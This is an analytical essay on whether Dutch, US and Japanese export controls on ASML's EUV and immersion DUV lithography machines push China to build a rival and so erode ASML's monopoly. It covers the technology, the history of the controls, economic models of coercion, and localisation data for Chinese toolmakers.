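# Do export controls erode the ASML monopoly they depend on?

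## Lithography, ASML's monopoly and the controls on it

ASML is a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which chip factories use to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. It is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. The factories that make the most advanced chips, including the processors that train and run large AI models, depend on them. This makes the machines a chokepoint, because whoever controls their supply can deny them to others. Since 2019 the United States and its allies have used this chokepoint to hold back China's chip industry, and with it China's supply of AI computing power.

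Many critics of the export controls accept that ASML has a monopoly but argue that using it to restrict exports erodes it, because Chinese factories that cannot buy from ASML will pay Chinese firms to build a replacement. Defenders answer that China had already set out to replace foreign machines, and that money alone cannot produce a rival to ASML. The dispute depends on what the machines do, who makes them, and which of them China may still buy.

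### What a lithography machine does

A factory coats a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, with a light-sensitive film. The lithography machine, or scanner, projects a shrunken pattern onto the film, repeating it one small field at a time across the wafer. A developer fluid then washes away part of the film, etching machines cut the pattern into the material underneath, and the factory repeats the process for the next layer. A modern 7-nanometre logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026) by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The paper argues for much tighter controls.

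The finest detail that a scanner can print in one exposure is roughly

k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the printing process and cannot fall below 0.25. Dutch export law uses this same formula, with k at 0.25, to sort machines.

Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light of 193 nanometres or longer and are "dry", meaning that they have air between the lens and the wafer. In air the aperture cannot exceed 1, so even a perfect dry machine has a resolution limit of about 48 nanometres. Immersion DUV uses the same 193-nanometre light but puts a layer of purified water under the lens, which allows a larger aperture. ASML's NXT:2000i has an aperture of 1.35 and a working resolution of 38 nanometres, according to Flaherty's *ASML sees export controls on latest DUV lithography equipment*.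 EUV instead uses light of 13.5 nanometres. A standard EUV machine has an aperture of only 0.33, but the formula still gives a limit of about 10 nanometres.

EUV light is hard to make and steer. An EUV machine produces it by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second with a laser. Almost every known material, including glass, absorbs the light, so the machine guides it to the wafer with extremely precise mirrors. Each machine contains over 100,000 parts and costs between $150 million and $400 million.

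A factory without EUV can still get below the 38-nanometre limit by multi-patterning, which spreads one layer over several exposures. An immersion scanner at its limit prints lines 38 nanometres wide with gaps of the same width, so its lines repeat every 76 nanometres. The tightest wires in a 7-nanometre-class chip repeat about every 40 nanometres. (The "7 nanometres" is the name of a generation and is no longer the size of any part.) The factory therefore prints every other wire, 80 nanometres apart, then shifts the pattern sideways and prints the missing wires in the gaps. An EUV machine prints the whole layer in one pass.

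In multi-patterning, the second set of wires has to land almost exactly midway between the wires of the first. Engineers call that accuracy overlay. An immersion scanner with poor overlay is of little use for multi-patterning, however sharp its lens. Dutch law also uses overlay to distinguish between immersion machines.

Using repeated exposures in place of EUV takes more machine time and ruins more chips. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the dozen or so most critical layers of a 7-nanometre chip need two to four exposures each, which adds between 12 and 36 passes per wafer. They put the total immersion-scanner time at one and a half to two times what TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, needs when it also uses EUV. Each extra pass also risks spoiling chips. If each one ruined 2% of them (an invented figure, since chipmakers keep the real one secret), 36 extra passes would leave fewer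 than half working.

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without owning an EUV machine. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that its 5-nanometre process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, with a yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) as low as 20%. These are outsiders' estimates, but there is no doubt that SMIC's costs are higher and its yield lower. SMIC would have no reason to make chips this way if it could buy EUV machines.

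### One supplier of EUV, two of immersion

ASML has no competitor in EUV, but in immersion DUV it accounts for about 90% of shipments, with Nikon of Japan second. Denying China immersion machines therefore requires the cooperation of both the Japanese and Dutch governments. Immersion machines are also easier to imitate than EUV machines, and SMIC has begun testing a Chinese-built immersion scanner.

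No second EUV supplier has emerged, for both engineering and business reasons. ASML needed €6 billion and 17 years of research and development to bring the technology to market at scale, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The mirrors come from a single firm, Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany, in which ASML owns a 24.9% stake. The light source comes from Cymer in California, which ASML bought in 2013. Nikon and Canon both worked on EUV and gave up. Entering the market makes little sense for a private company. It would have to recreate the optics and the light source, then sell to the few companies that make chips at this level, such as Intel, Samsung and TSMC. One of them would have to trust an unproven machine in a factory that costs $10–20 billion to build.

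### The controls from 2019 to 2025

Controls on chipmaking equipment date from the Cold War. In 1996 they carried over into the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than forty states that agree on lists of goods with both civilian and military uses. The European Union copies those lists into its own law, and each member state decides on licences for its own exporters.

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship one EUV machine, priced at $150 million, to a Chinese customer whom press reports identified as SMIC. *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, a Reuters investigation by Alper, Sterling and Nellis (2020), reports that American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. US law allowed this if American parts made up more than 25% of the machine's value, but a Commerce Department audit found that they did not. So Secretary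 of State Mike Pompeo urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to block the sale in June 2019, and in July the White House gave Rutte an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology.

ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June 2019, and the Dutch government did not issue another. The expiry date comes from the Dutch foreign ministry's public database, but accounts of the lobbying rely on unnamed officials. Later writers, including Fedasiuk and Torres, call this a ban, though formally the government declined to renew a licence. The effect has been the same, as ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

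The United States has no lithography manufacturer, but American firms make many of the other machines in a chip factory. In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that greatly widened the range of chipmaking equipment that needs an American licence. IAPS explains that the US restrictions now overlap, with some applying to particular machines, some to particular buyers, and some to what the buyer intends to make.

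Two American instruments shaped the later controls. The Entity List names foreign companies, including Huawei, and exporters need a licence from BIS to send them goods under American jurisdiction. The foreign direct product rule extends that jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools, so a Japanese toolmaker may need American permission to ship to China.

Multi-patterning needs advanced etching machines as well as scanners. In a written question of September 2024 (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*, 2024), the opposition member Laurens Dassen complained that American firms could sell these etching machines to China until October 2022, years after Washington had pressed the Dutch government over EUV. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, did not dispute this and replied that she could not discuss talks with foreign partners.

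**The Dutch and Japanese measures of 2023.** In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments met in Washington and reportedly agreed informally to restrict some lithography machines. They never published the terms. On 8 March the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced controls in a letter to parliament, the government's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023). She wrote that she would have preferred a joint listing under the Wassenaar Arrangement, but that it decides by consensus and Russia, a member, could block the listing. The Netherlands instead used an EU rule that lets member states add goods to their own control lists on grounds of public security. Japan's measures took effect in late July.

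The order, Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), appeared in the government gazette on 30 June 2023 and took effect on 1 September. It requires a licence for any scanner that combines a resolution of 45 nanometres or finer with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or better. No dry machine can meet the resolution test, so among DUV scanners the order covers only the most accurate immersion machines, which in ASML's catalogue are the NXT:2000i and its successors. The text does not mention China, and Dutch ministers always describe the policy as country-neutral. Few accepted that description, and the trade magazine Bits&Chips, in *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*, called it no secret that the government would probably refuse licences for Chinese customers.

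The Dutch controls still did not cover the NXT:1980i, the model just below their threshold. In October 2023 BIS removed the minimum American content that certain lithography machines needed to fall under US controls, a change Pan and Cao covered at the time in *How the latest US chip export controls exposed China's weak link*. That minimum had kept Washington from vetoing the sale of an EUV machine in 2019. After the change, the minimum no longer protected sales of the much less capable NXT:1980i, at least to factories making advanced chips.

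The Dutch government then added the older models to its own control list. The amending order, Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024), was published on 6 September 2024 and took effect the next day. It adds immersion scanners with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, which are the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The practical change was limited. ASML (2024) said that day that it would now apply for these licences in The Hague instead of Washington, because the American rule gives way where the exporting country controls the machine itself. The company expected no effect on its finances. The ministry expected nine licence applications at first and five a year after that. Officials would judge each one separately, "so this is not an export ban", according to the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure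 for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024).

On 2 December 2024, BIS issued two more rules. One added 140 entities to the Entity List and placed special restrictions on foreign-made goods for nine of them and seven existing entries, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). The other, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), widened the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment and restricted software that unlocks a DUV scanner for multi-patterning work. But BIS exempted equipment shipped from a group of allied countries that includes the Netherlands and Japan, so the Dutch government still mainly decided what ASML could export from Veldhoven.

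Two further Dutch orders in 2025 completed the present list. The earlier, Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025), took effect on 1 April. It covers machines that measure and inspect patterns on the wafer, software that optimises DUV masks (the plates that carry the pattern), and equipment that raises a controlled scanner's output by 1% or more. All of these help a factory get more out of scanners it already owns. Fedasiuk and Torres date the Dutch control on measuring and inspection tools to September 2024, but that month's order does not cover those tools.

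The later order, Staatscourant's *Intrekking van de Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen* (2025), applies from 15 November 2025 and mostly removes duplicate controls. The EU had by then put the best immersion scanners on its common list, which binds all member states, so the Dutch government took them off its own list. The NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i remain under Dutch controls only.

### What China can still buy in December 2026

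| Machine | What sets it apart | Rule on exports | Position of Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 13.5-nanometre light | Licence; none in force for China since June 2019 | Cannot buy |
| Immersion DUV, NXT:2000i and later | Overlay of 1.50 nm or better | Dutch licence from September 2023, EU-wide list from November 2025 | Refusal expected |
| Immersion DUV, NXT:1970i and 1980i | Overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | Dutch licence from September 2024 | Can buy, case by case |
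| Dry DUV | Resolution coarser than 45 nm | No Dutch licence for the machine itself | Can buy |

The control on EUV exports has held despite a scare. In June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, reportedly voiced concern that EUV technology had reached China. ASML denied having shipped any EUV system, or any component designed specifically for one. Industry observers were also sceptical. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) points out that the machine weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in cargo planes and needs extensive installation and servicing. On 10 July the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the authorities had no cause for enforcement action at that point (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, 2026). He would not discuss what Washington had or had not shared, and there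 is no published evidence that EUV technology reached China.

The dispute over controls centers on the older immersion scanners. Multi-patterning in China relies largely on one of these, the NXT:1980i, which Chinese firms bought in quantity while they could do so freely. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that close to 90 of the 129 immersion scanners ASML shipped worldwide in 2024 went to China. The figure is approximate because they applied China's 70% share of ASML's immersion sales to the number of machines. Licensing also depends on knowing who the buyer is, and IAPS reports that Huawei has used networks of affiliated companies to obtain machines it could not order in its own name. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would press allies to block access to these older machines as well, but it had not become law by late November.

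China is therefore still a large customer. It supplied more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024 and nearly a third in 2025, and ASML expects about 20% in 2026, according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. ASML's finance chief argued in October 2026 that limiting sales further would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. ASML has a financial interest in making that argument, but it could still be correct.

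Dassen had raised the same worry with Klever two years earlier, from a government's point of view. He wrote that lithography is one of the few technologies, perhaps the only one, for which China depends on Europe, and that Europe would lose this leverage if withholding the technology forced China to develop its own. Klever answered that she took note of his view and that an export control is not an export ban. She did not address whether a government can use this monopoly against a large buyer without leading the buyer to develop an alternative.

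## What counts as erosion, and the argument in five steps

Export controls turn ASML's monopoly into a lever over China. People who warn that the controls will erode that monopoly could have any of these events in mind:

- ASML loses sales inside China.
- ASML faces a rival outside China.
- China becomes able to make advanced chips in volume without ASML.

Each of these can happen without the others, though critics often treat them as one process. Suppose a Chinese firm builds an EUV machine that prints a third as many wafers an hour as ASML's, breaks down often and costs twice as much. TSMC, Samsung and Intel would not consider buying it, so ASML would keep its monopoly everywhere outside China. But a Chinese factory that cannot buy from ASML would take the machine, and if the state covered its losses, it could make advanced chips in volume. Export controls would then have lost their leverage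 over China, even though ASML's sales to the rest of the world had not changed.

ASML can also lose revenue without China getting much closer to making advanced chips. It earns nothing from EUV sales in China because export controls block them, as intended. Chinese firms could take over the Chinese market for dry DUV scanners, which would reduce ASML's revenue but would do little by itself to help China print 5-nanometre chips.

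One kind of loss may still lead to another. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, by Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that unilateral American controls have "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to replace American tools, and that the lost revenue will cut into American toolmakers' research. Two of those toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, paid for the report. It also describes non-American toolmakers winning Chinese business that American firms lost, so its argument does not fully apply to a Dutch company. For lithography, the more plausible link is that a poor Chinese machine would improve as Chinese factories used it, and after some years might be good enough to sell abroad.

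China's independence from ASML is also a matter of degree. SMIC's 7-nanometre chips still depend on ASML's immersion scanners. A factory making a few thousand good chips a month might meet the needs of China's armed forces but leave its AI companies far short.

### The five premises

The claim that the controls undermine themselves rests on a chain of five premises:

1. Without controls, Chinese chipmakers would have kept buying ASML machines and left domestic toolmakers without customers.
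2. The controls reserve those customers for domestic toolmakers.
3. The controls draw in state money that would not have come otherwise.
4. A Chinese rival lacked customers and money, rather than knowledge and time.
5. The rival arrives soon enough that the loss outweighs what denial gained in the meantime.

Guaranteed customers and extra state money are separate routes to a rival machine, so the critics' argument can hold even if one of them turns out to be minor. It fails if Chinese toolmakers mainly lack knowledge and time, because extra customers and money would then speed them up only a little.

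The best-known reply to the critics, Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, also comes from CSIS. Allen points out that China planned to replace foreign machines long before the controls. A technical roadmap from September 2015 already called for Chinese-made immersion scanners before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. The roadmap is good evidence of what Beijing wanted but weaker evidence of what chip factories would have bought, because a factory manager wants the machine that yields the most working chips, and that was ASML's. Beijing could have wanted a rival to ASML for decades while SMIC kept buying ASML's machines.

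Allen's examples from other industries bear more directly on what buyers do. China came to dominate solar cells, and the equipment for making them, although the United States never restricted exports of that equipment. Its electric car industry grew up partly around Tesla's Shanghai factory, which now gets over 95% of its parts locally, from suppliers that also serve Tesla's competitors. So Chinese firms can displace foreign ones without the help of an export ban. Allen thinks chipmaking equipment is different mainly because it is far more complex. A critic could accept that and still argue that the examples show how much customers and money can help a Chinese industry advance.

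The claim about reserved customers concerns what economists would call a protected market, in which customers must buy from domestic suppliers because better foreign products are barred. The possibility of a ban can have the same effect. In 2019, Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a leading Chinese maker of memory chips, began a campaign to remove American equipment from its factories. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers reportedly worked on it full time, though no significant American controls applied to YMTC then. For critics, this shows how far the effect of controls spreads. But it also suggests that lifting a control would not bring the customers back, since they would still fear a ban.

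The dispute over state money is about how much China would have spent without the controls. Allen argues by analogy that if the United States began selling nuclear submarines to China, China would buy them, copy them and go on funding its own shipyards, because it would never trust the sales to continue. The comparison is fair for the state's own spending. It applies less well to customers, because a navy is part of the state and a chip factory has to sell its chips.

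The premise that customers and money were what a rival lacked is the hardest to test, because the controls also take things away from Chinese toolmakers. Until October 2022, foreign firms could generally sell them critical parts and expert advice, but American rules have since cut off much of that help. CSIS therefore argues that the controls clearly made China's government and companies want domestic machines more, but that this does not by itself produce the machines faster. The dispute is over the acceleration, meaning how much earlier a rival machine arrives because of the controls. It could be several years, nothing, or even negative, if losing foreign parts and expertise slowed Chinese firms more than the new customers and money sped them up.

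Even if export controls greatly accelerate the erosion of ASML's monopoly, critics still have to show that the harm of losing that leverage early outweighs the benefit of the years of denial.

### Why a threatened country builds a worse substitute

The theory behind the critics' argument comes from political science and economics, and its standard examples are payments and the internet. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how global networks come to depend on a few hubs. Businesses gather around the supplier that already has the most customers, because it is cheaper or because it learns more from serving them. A government with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. One of their main cases is SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging system that banks use to arrange international transfers.

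Each side of the ASML dispute can find support in Farrell and Newman's account. Hubs are very hard to displace in the short to medium term, because a challenger needs many users to move at once. But users stay only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and a government that exploits a hub adds to the drawbacks. In April 2018 the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American chips. Farrell and Newman report that this appears to have led Beijing to a major rethink of its reliance on foreign chipmakers. They don't predict precisely how quickly such a response erodes a hub, but they think change could come faster if America's allies turned against the policy, since allies often control hubs themselves or could build alternatives. ASML's hub is in the Netherlands, so Washington depends on an ally from the start.

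Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn the response into a mathematical model. It has a dominant country, the hegemon, which supplies an input that other countries' firms want, and it runs in three stages:

1. Each government sets taxes, subsidies and limits for its own firms, knowing that the hegemon may threaten them later.
2. The hegemon makes foreign firms an offer: accept its demands, or lose access to the input.
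3. The firms accept or refuse, and then produce.

A firm accepts the hegemon's demands as long as complying leaves it no worse off than being cut off. The hegemon's power is therefore the gap between what the firm earns with the input and without it. In an invented example, a factory earns 100 with the foreign machine and 40 with a domestic one, so the hegemon can demand concessions worth up to 60. If a government subsidy improves the domestic machine until the factory would earn 70 with it, the hegemon can demand only 30, so its power has halved even though the domestic machine is still worse.

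The subsidy has to come before the threat, because nobody can build a substitute quickly after losing access. The government also has a reason to discourage its firms from using the foreign product while it is still on sale. Domestic products in the model get better as more local firms use them, so every firm that buys abroad weakens the fallback. In the simplest version of the model, each country cuts itself off completely, and every country ends up worse off than if there had been no hegemon. That result is an extreme case, and the general model predicts only a tendency in that direction.

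A second result concerns how quickly power falls once an alternative exists. Suppose the hegemon controls a share *s* of the foreign supply of some input and withholds it. The cost of that input to the buyer is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ^ (1 ÷ (e − 1))

where *e* measures how easily buyers can replace one supplier's product with another's. With *e* at 2, withholding 85% of supply multiplies the cost by about 6.7, and withholding 95% multiplies it by 20. At 100% the cost is infinite. Power thus rises steeply near full control and falls just as steeply when a small competitor appears. By this reasoning, a Chinese machine would not need anything like ASML's market share to do serious damage to the lever.

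The formula probably overstates the danger for lithography because it assumes the buyer can get as much of the alternative as it wants at the going price. A firm that builds five EUV machines a year could not offer that. The model also assumes that a subsidy will produce a domestic alternative that works, though not very well. China had no EUV machine to subsidise in 2019, and the two sides dispute whether money could produce one. Clayton and colleagues list the time needed to build an alternative among the topics they leave to later research.

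The model also suggests that a hegemon can keep more of its power by committing to use less of it, because other countries then have less reason to prepare. This works for a hegemon that wants concessions from its customers. But the United States wants China to have no EUV machines at all, so a promise to keep selling them would defeat the purpose. It could only promise restraint on older machines, and Allen doubts that Beijing would believe any such promise.

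### Foreign availability

American export law has its own test for a control that has stopped working, called foreign availability. The rules are in BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, and they apply to items that the United States controls for national security reasons. A company can ask for an assessment by submitting evidence. BIS must then establish four things:

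- The target country makes the item itself or can get it from a third country.
- The source is outside American jurisdiction.
- The quantity is large enough to make the control ineffective. For China and other countries on a list in the rules, this means enough to meet the country's military needs.
- The quality is comparable, judged by function, performance, ease of maintenance and service life, among other things.

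If the item meets all four criteria, the Commerce Department lifts the control unless the president overrides the finding. A president who overrides it must negotiate with the countries supplying the item to end its availability.

The test once had more force. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a 1988 amendment allowed the government to keep unilateral national security controls only on items that were not available abroad. The current statute in the U.S. Code states only that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad are generally less effective, and that multilateral controls work best.

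BIS has applied the test to a chipmaking tool. In July 2014 the trade association SEMI asked it to assess plasma etching machines, or etchers. Officials visited a company in China that made etchers above the control threshold and a factory there that used a Chinese-made one. A notice in the Federal Register (2015) announced in February that China could get enough etchers of comparable quality from Chinese sources to make the American control ineffective. In May a further rule in the Federal Register (2015) made the etchers eligible for a licence exception. The finding probably helps explain the American etcher sales to China that Laurens Dassen later complained about in the Dutch parliament.

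The etcher case shows that a Chinese toolmaker could catch up in one part of chipmaking while a control was in force. It cannot show that the control caused this, because BIS does not have to determine why an alternative exists. BIS also does not have to consider whether anyone outside China would buy the alternative, so a rival's lack of foreign customers would not prevent a control from being lifted.

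The test would work oddly for ASML's machines. ASML is itself a source outside the United States, so EUV would become available to China as soon as the Dutch government allowed the sales. The test might also give the wrong result for a Chinese EUV machine. A slow, unreliable machine could fail on comparable quality and still let China make advanced chips in volume. A handful of machines could count as a sufficient quantity because they covered China's military needs, while Chinese AI companies remained short of chips.

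### Deny now or wait: an illustrative calculation

The premise that the harm from an early rival exceeds the benefit of denial depends partly on arithmetic. The invented numbers below show how the answer changes with the assumptions.

Suppose a Chinese rival to ASML will arrive in year 15 or ten years after a government starts denying China machines, whichever is sooner. Denial has value every year until the rival arrives and none after that. Starting denial in year 0 brings the rival's arrival forward to year 10, but starting in year 5 leaves it at year 15.

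If denial is worth 1 unit every year, the two policies tie. Each gives ten years of denial, worth 10 units.

Now suppose that the yearly value doubles every five years, as it might if computing power mattered more and more to AI. Denial is worth 1 unit a year for the first five years, 2 a year for the next five and 4 a year for the five after that. Starting in year 0 gives 5 + 10 = 15 units. Starting in year 5 gives 10 + 20 = 30, because the ten years of denial come when each year is worth more. Starting after year 5 would only shorten the denial, since the rival comes in year 15 regardless.

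This is the critics' best case for patience, but it leaves out the ASML machines that Chinese factories would buy during the five years and keep using after denial began. If this installed fleet cut the effect of the later denial by half, waiting would be worth 15 units, the same as denying at once. If the yearly value were constant, waiting would be worth only 5, half as much as immediate denial. A fleet of fixed size would matter less as demand for chips grew, but buyers who expect a ban stock up. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and of ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, said that Chinese customers were still digesting the equipment they had bought.

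The case for waiting also disappears if the controls don't speed up the rival. The rival then arrives in year 15 whatever the government does, and denial that starts immediately lasts five years longer.

| Assumption | Denial starts | Rival arrives | Constant value | Value doubling every five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival comes ten years after denial, or in year 15 | Year 0 | Year 10 | 10 | 15 |
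| Same | Year 5 | Year 15 | 10 | 30 |
| Same, and machines bought while waiting halve the effect | Year 5 | Year 15 | 5 | 15 |
| No acceleration | Year 0 | Year 15 | 15 | 35 |
| No acceleration | Year 5 | Year 15 | 10 | 30 |
| China starts preparing in year 0 out of fear | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 | 10 |

Small accelerations can matter when value is growing, because the years lost are the last and most valuable ones. Denial from year 0 would be worth 27 units if it brought the rival forward by only two years, to year 13, while waiting until year 5 would be worth 30. But waiting would also be worth 27 if the fleet weakened the later denial by a tenth.

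The last row of the table may be closest to what happened. The calculation so far starts the ten-year clock when denial begins, but in Clayton and colleagues' account governments prepare as soon as they foresee a threat, and YMTC started replacing American tools before any serious control applied to it. If the ZTE affair started the clock in 2018, holding off on lithography controls would not have delayed the rival. China would have prepared at the same speed and bought ASML's machines in the meantime.

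## Do the controls give Chinese toolmakers a protected market?

Critics first argue that the controls reserved customers for Chinese toolmakers. The evidence for this is good, but it fits etching machines much better than scanners. ASML, which makes scanners, had its best years yet in China after the controls were introduced.

### What a toolmaker learns from its customers

A machine that works well in its maker's laboratory will often drift, shed dust or break down once it runs day and night. A factory therefore spends months testing whether a new model is good enough for commercial production, a process called qualification. The factory's engineers run wafers through the machine, compare its yield with that of the machine it would replace, and report faults to the maker. The maker changes the design, and the factory tests it again.

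The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University listed five things that could speed up China's toolmakers: collaboration with the factories that buy their machines, foreign components, subsidies, copied or stolen designs, and engineers who return from jobs abroad. CSET wrote that refining a machine takes years of testing and feedback from buyers, and that Chinese toolmakers had struggled to find factories willing to take part.

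The factories had good reason to refuse. Suppose a factory sells $1 billion of chips a year at a yield of 90%, and a cheaper domestic machine lowers the yield to 88%. The factory loses about $22 million a year, which can quickly exceed whatever it saved on the purchase. (The numbers are invented, but the yields of real factories are worth this kind of money.)

*U.S. semiconductor export controls might actually give China the edge*, a June 2023 article in The China Project, describes a vicious cycle. Chinese toolmakers sold little, so they could not pay for much research or attract specialist parts suppliers. Their machines stayed behind, and factories kept avoiding them. In 2021 the American toolmaker Applied Materials spent more on research than the five largest listed Chinese toolmakers earned in revenue. A protected market would break the cycle, because factories would have to use the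 worse machines and help improve them.

### Demand for Chinese tools before the controls

Chinese toolmakers had only about 10–15% of their home market before the allies tightened their export controls, according to Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell in CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. The Chinese state had supported the toolmakers since 2014, and the paper attributes their small share despite this support to weak demand from Chinese factories. This supports the critics' premise that the factories would have kept buying foreign tools if left to choose.

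Evidence in an earlier CSIS paper by Gregory Allen suggests that the premise is too strong for equipment as a whole. Allen found that research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew extremely fast from 2015, then somewhat more slowly after 2021. Their revenue growth also slowed a little after the 2022 and 2023 controls, though it stayed high. Domestic toolmakers were small in the earlier period, but they did have customers.

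The premise holds better for scanners. China's 2015 roadmap called for half of the country's 90-nanometre lithography machines to be Chinese-made before 2020. In 2023, according to The China Project, the only Chinese scanner maker, Shanghai Microelectronics Equipment (SMEE), could print nothing finer than 90 nanometres, and nobody had verified that any factory used its machines for mass production. Factories could and did buy foreign dry scanners for this work.

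The memory maker YMTC was an early exception. Its 2019 campaign to replace American equipment led to several major new partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. Fearing future controls, YMTC offered them the collaboration that other factories had refused. The US government did put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022.

YMTC is still working on the campaign seven years after it began. In November, Wang (2026) reported in *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* that the company plans to buy up to 70% of the equipment for its fourth factory from Chinese suppliers, a much larger share than in its existing factories. Li (2026) reports in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* that YMTC's most advanced memory still depends on foreign tools. Replacing foreign tools is also easier for YMTC than for a processor maker, because its chips stack memory cells in many layers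 and so rely more on etching and deposition (laying down thin films of material) and less on the finest lithography.

### What the localisation figures count

The localisation rate is the share of equipment bought in China that comes from Chinese suppliers. Figures published within two years of each other range from under 10% to 35%, because they count different things.

| Year | Chinese suppliers' share | What it counts | Compiled by |
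|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9.6% | Money spent by customers operating in China | Allen |
| 2023 | 15% | Money spent in the Chinese market, estimated separately | Bernstein, an equity research firm |
| 2024 | About 25% | Tools installed in Chinese factories | Jiwei, a Chinese chip analysis firm |
| 2025 | About 23% | Money Chinese companies spent on new tools | Jiwei |
| 2025 | About 35% | Tools installed in Chinese factories | Jiwei |

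The Korean newspaper report *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) distinguishes Chinese toolmakers' share of spending from their share of installed machines. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) gives the same two figures for installed tools. Allen's 9.6% can't be compared directly with the 35%, because it is a share of spending rather than of machines. Measured in money, the Chinese share rose from between 10% and 15% in 2023 to 23% in 2025. Allen's figure is only loosely comparable even with these spending shares, because it appears to include foreign-owned factories in China, which have less reason to buy Chinese tools.

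The installed figure is also ambiguous. If it covers every tool in Chinese factories, a rise of ten percentage points in one year is surprisingly large. If the factories had added 30% to their stock of tools in 2025, about two-thirds of the additions would have had to be Chinese, although Chinese suppliers received less than a quarter of the money spent. The figure more likely covers only the tools installed during the year. In that case, the average Chinese tool cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one, which makes sense because the foreign purchases include scanners.

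Shivakumar and colleagues treat the 35% as a market share and conclude that China has beaten its official target of 30% for 2025. But the 30% target in the 2015 roadmap was for equipment that makes 14- to 20-nanometre chips. Allen found that almost all the machines Chinese firms sold in 2023 were for older generations of chips.

Still, by any of these measures, Chinese toolmakers are gaining ground quickly. Their share of the tools installed in China is well above the roughly 20% that South Korean toolmakers hold in South Korea, home to Samsung and SK Hynix. Most of the eight leading Chinese toolmakers reported double-digit revenue growth in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growing 69%.

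It is less clear how much of this the controls caused. Estimates of Chinese firms' share of spending in 2023 are close to the 10–15% they held before the American rule of October 2022, perhaps because qualifying tools takes time. By the time the share rose, Chinese factories were also adding capacity for AI and memory chips. *China's chip equipment makers ramp up expansion* (Chen, 2026) attributes the toolmakers' growth to both that boom and import substitution. A worldwide equipment shortage also pushes Chinese buyers towards whoever can deliver.

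### The unpublished 50% rule

Beijing itself has started to reserve part of the market for Chinese toolmakers. In December 2025 Reuters reported that chipmakers must use at least 50% Chinese-made equipment when they add capacity (Daily Sabah, *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers*, 2025). No public document contains the rule. Reuters relied on three people familiar with the matter, who said officials had told companies seeking approval to build or expand a factory to prove through their procurement tenders that half of the equipment would be Chinese (GDN Online).

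Officials grant waivers from the rule for advanced factories, and Chinese firms cannot make enough lithography machines to meet demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tells chipmakers to use homegrown chipmaking tools*. There seem to be no later reports that Beijing has changed or dropped the rule. YMTC plans to go well beyond the rule's requirement at its fourth factory.

A factory can meet the 50% requirement for Chinese equipment without buying any Chinese scanners. Suppose officials measure the share by spending, and scanners take up a quarter of a factory's equipment budget (an illustrative figure). If every scanner comes from ASML, the factory can still reach 50% by buying two-thirds of everything else from Chinese firms. The rule therefore puts strong pressure on foreign suppliers of etching, deposition and cleaning machines, and very little on ASML.

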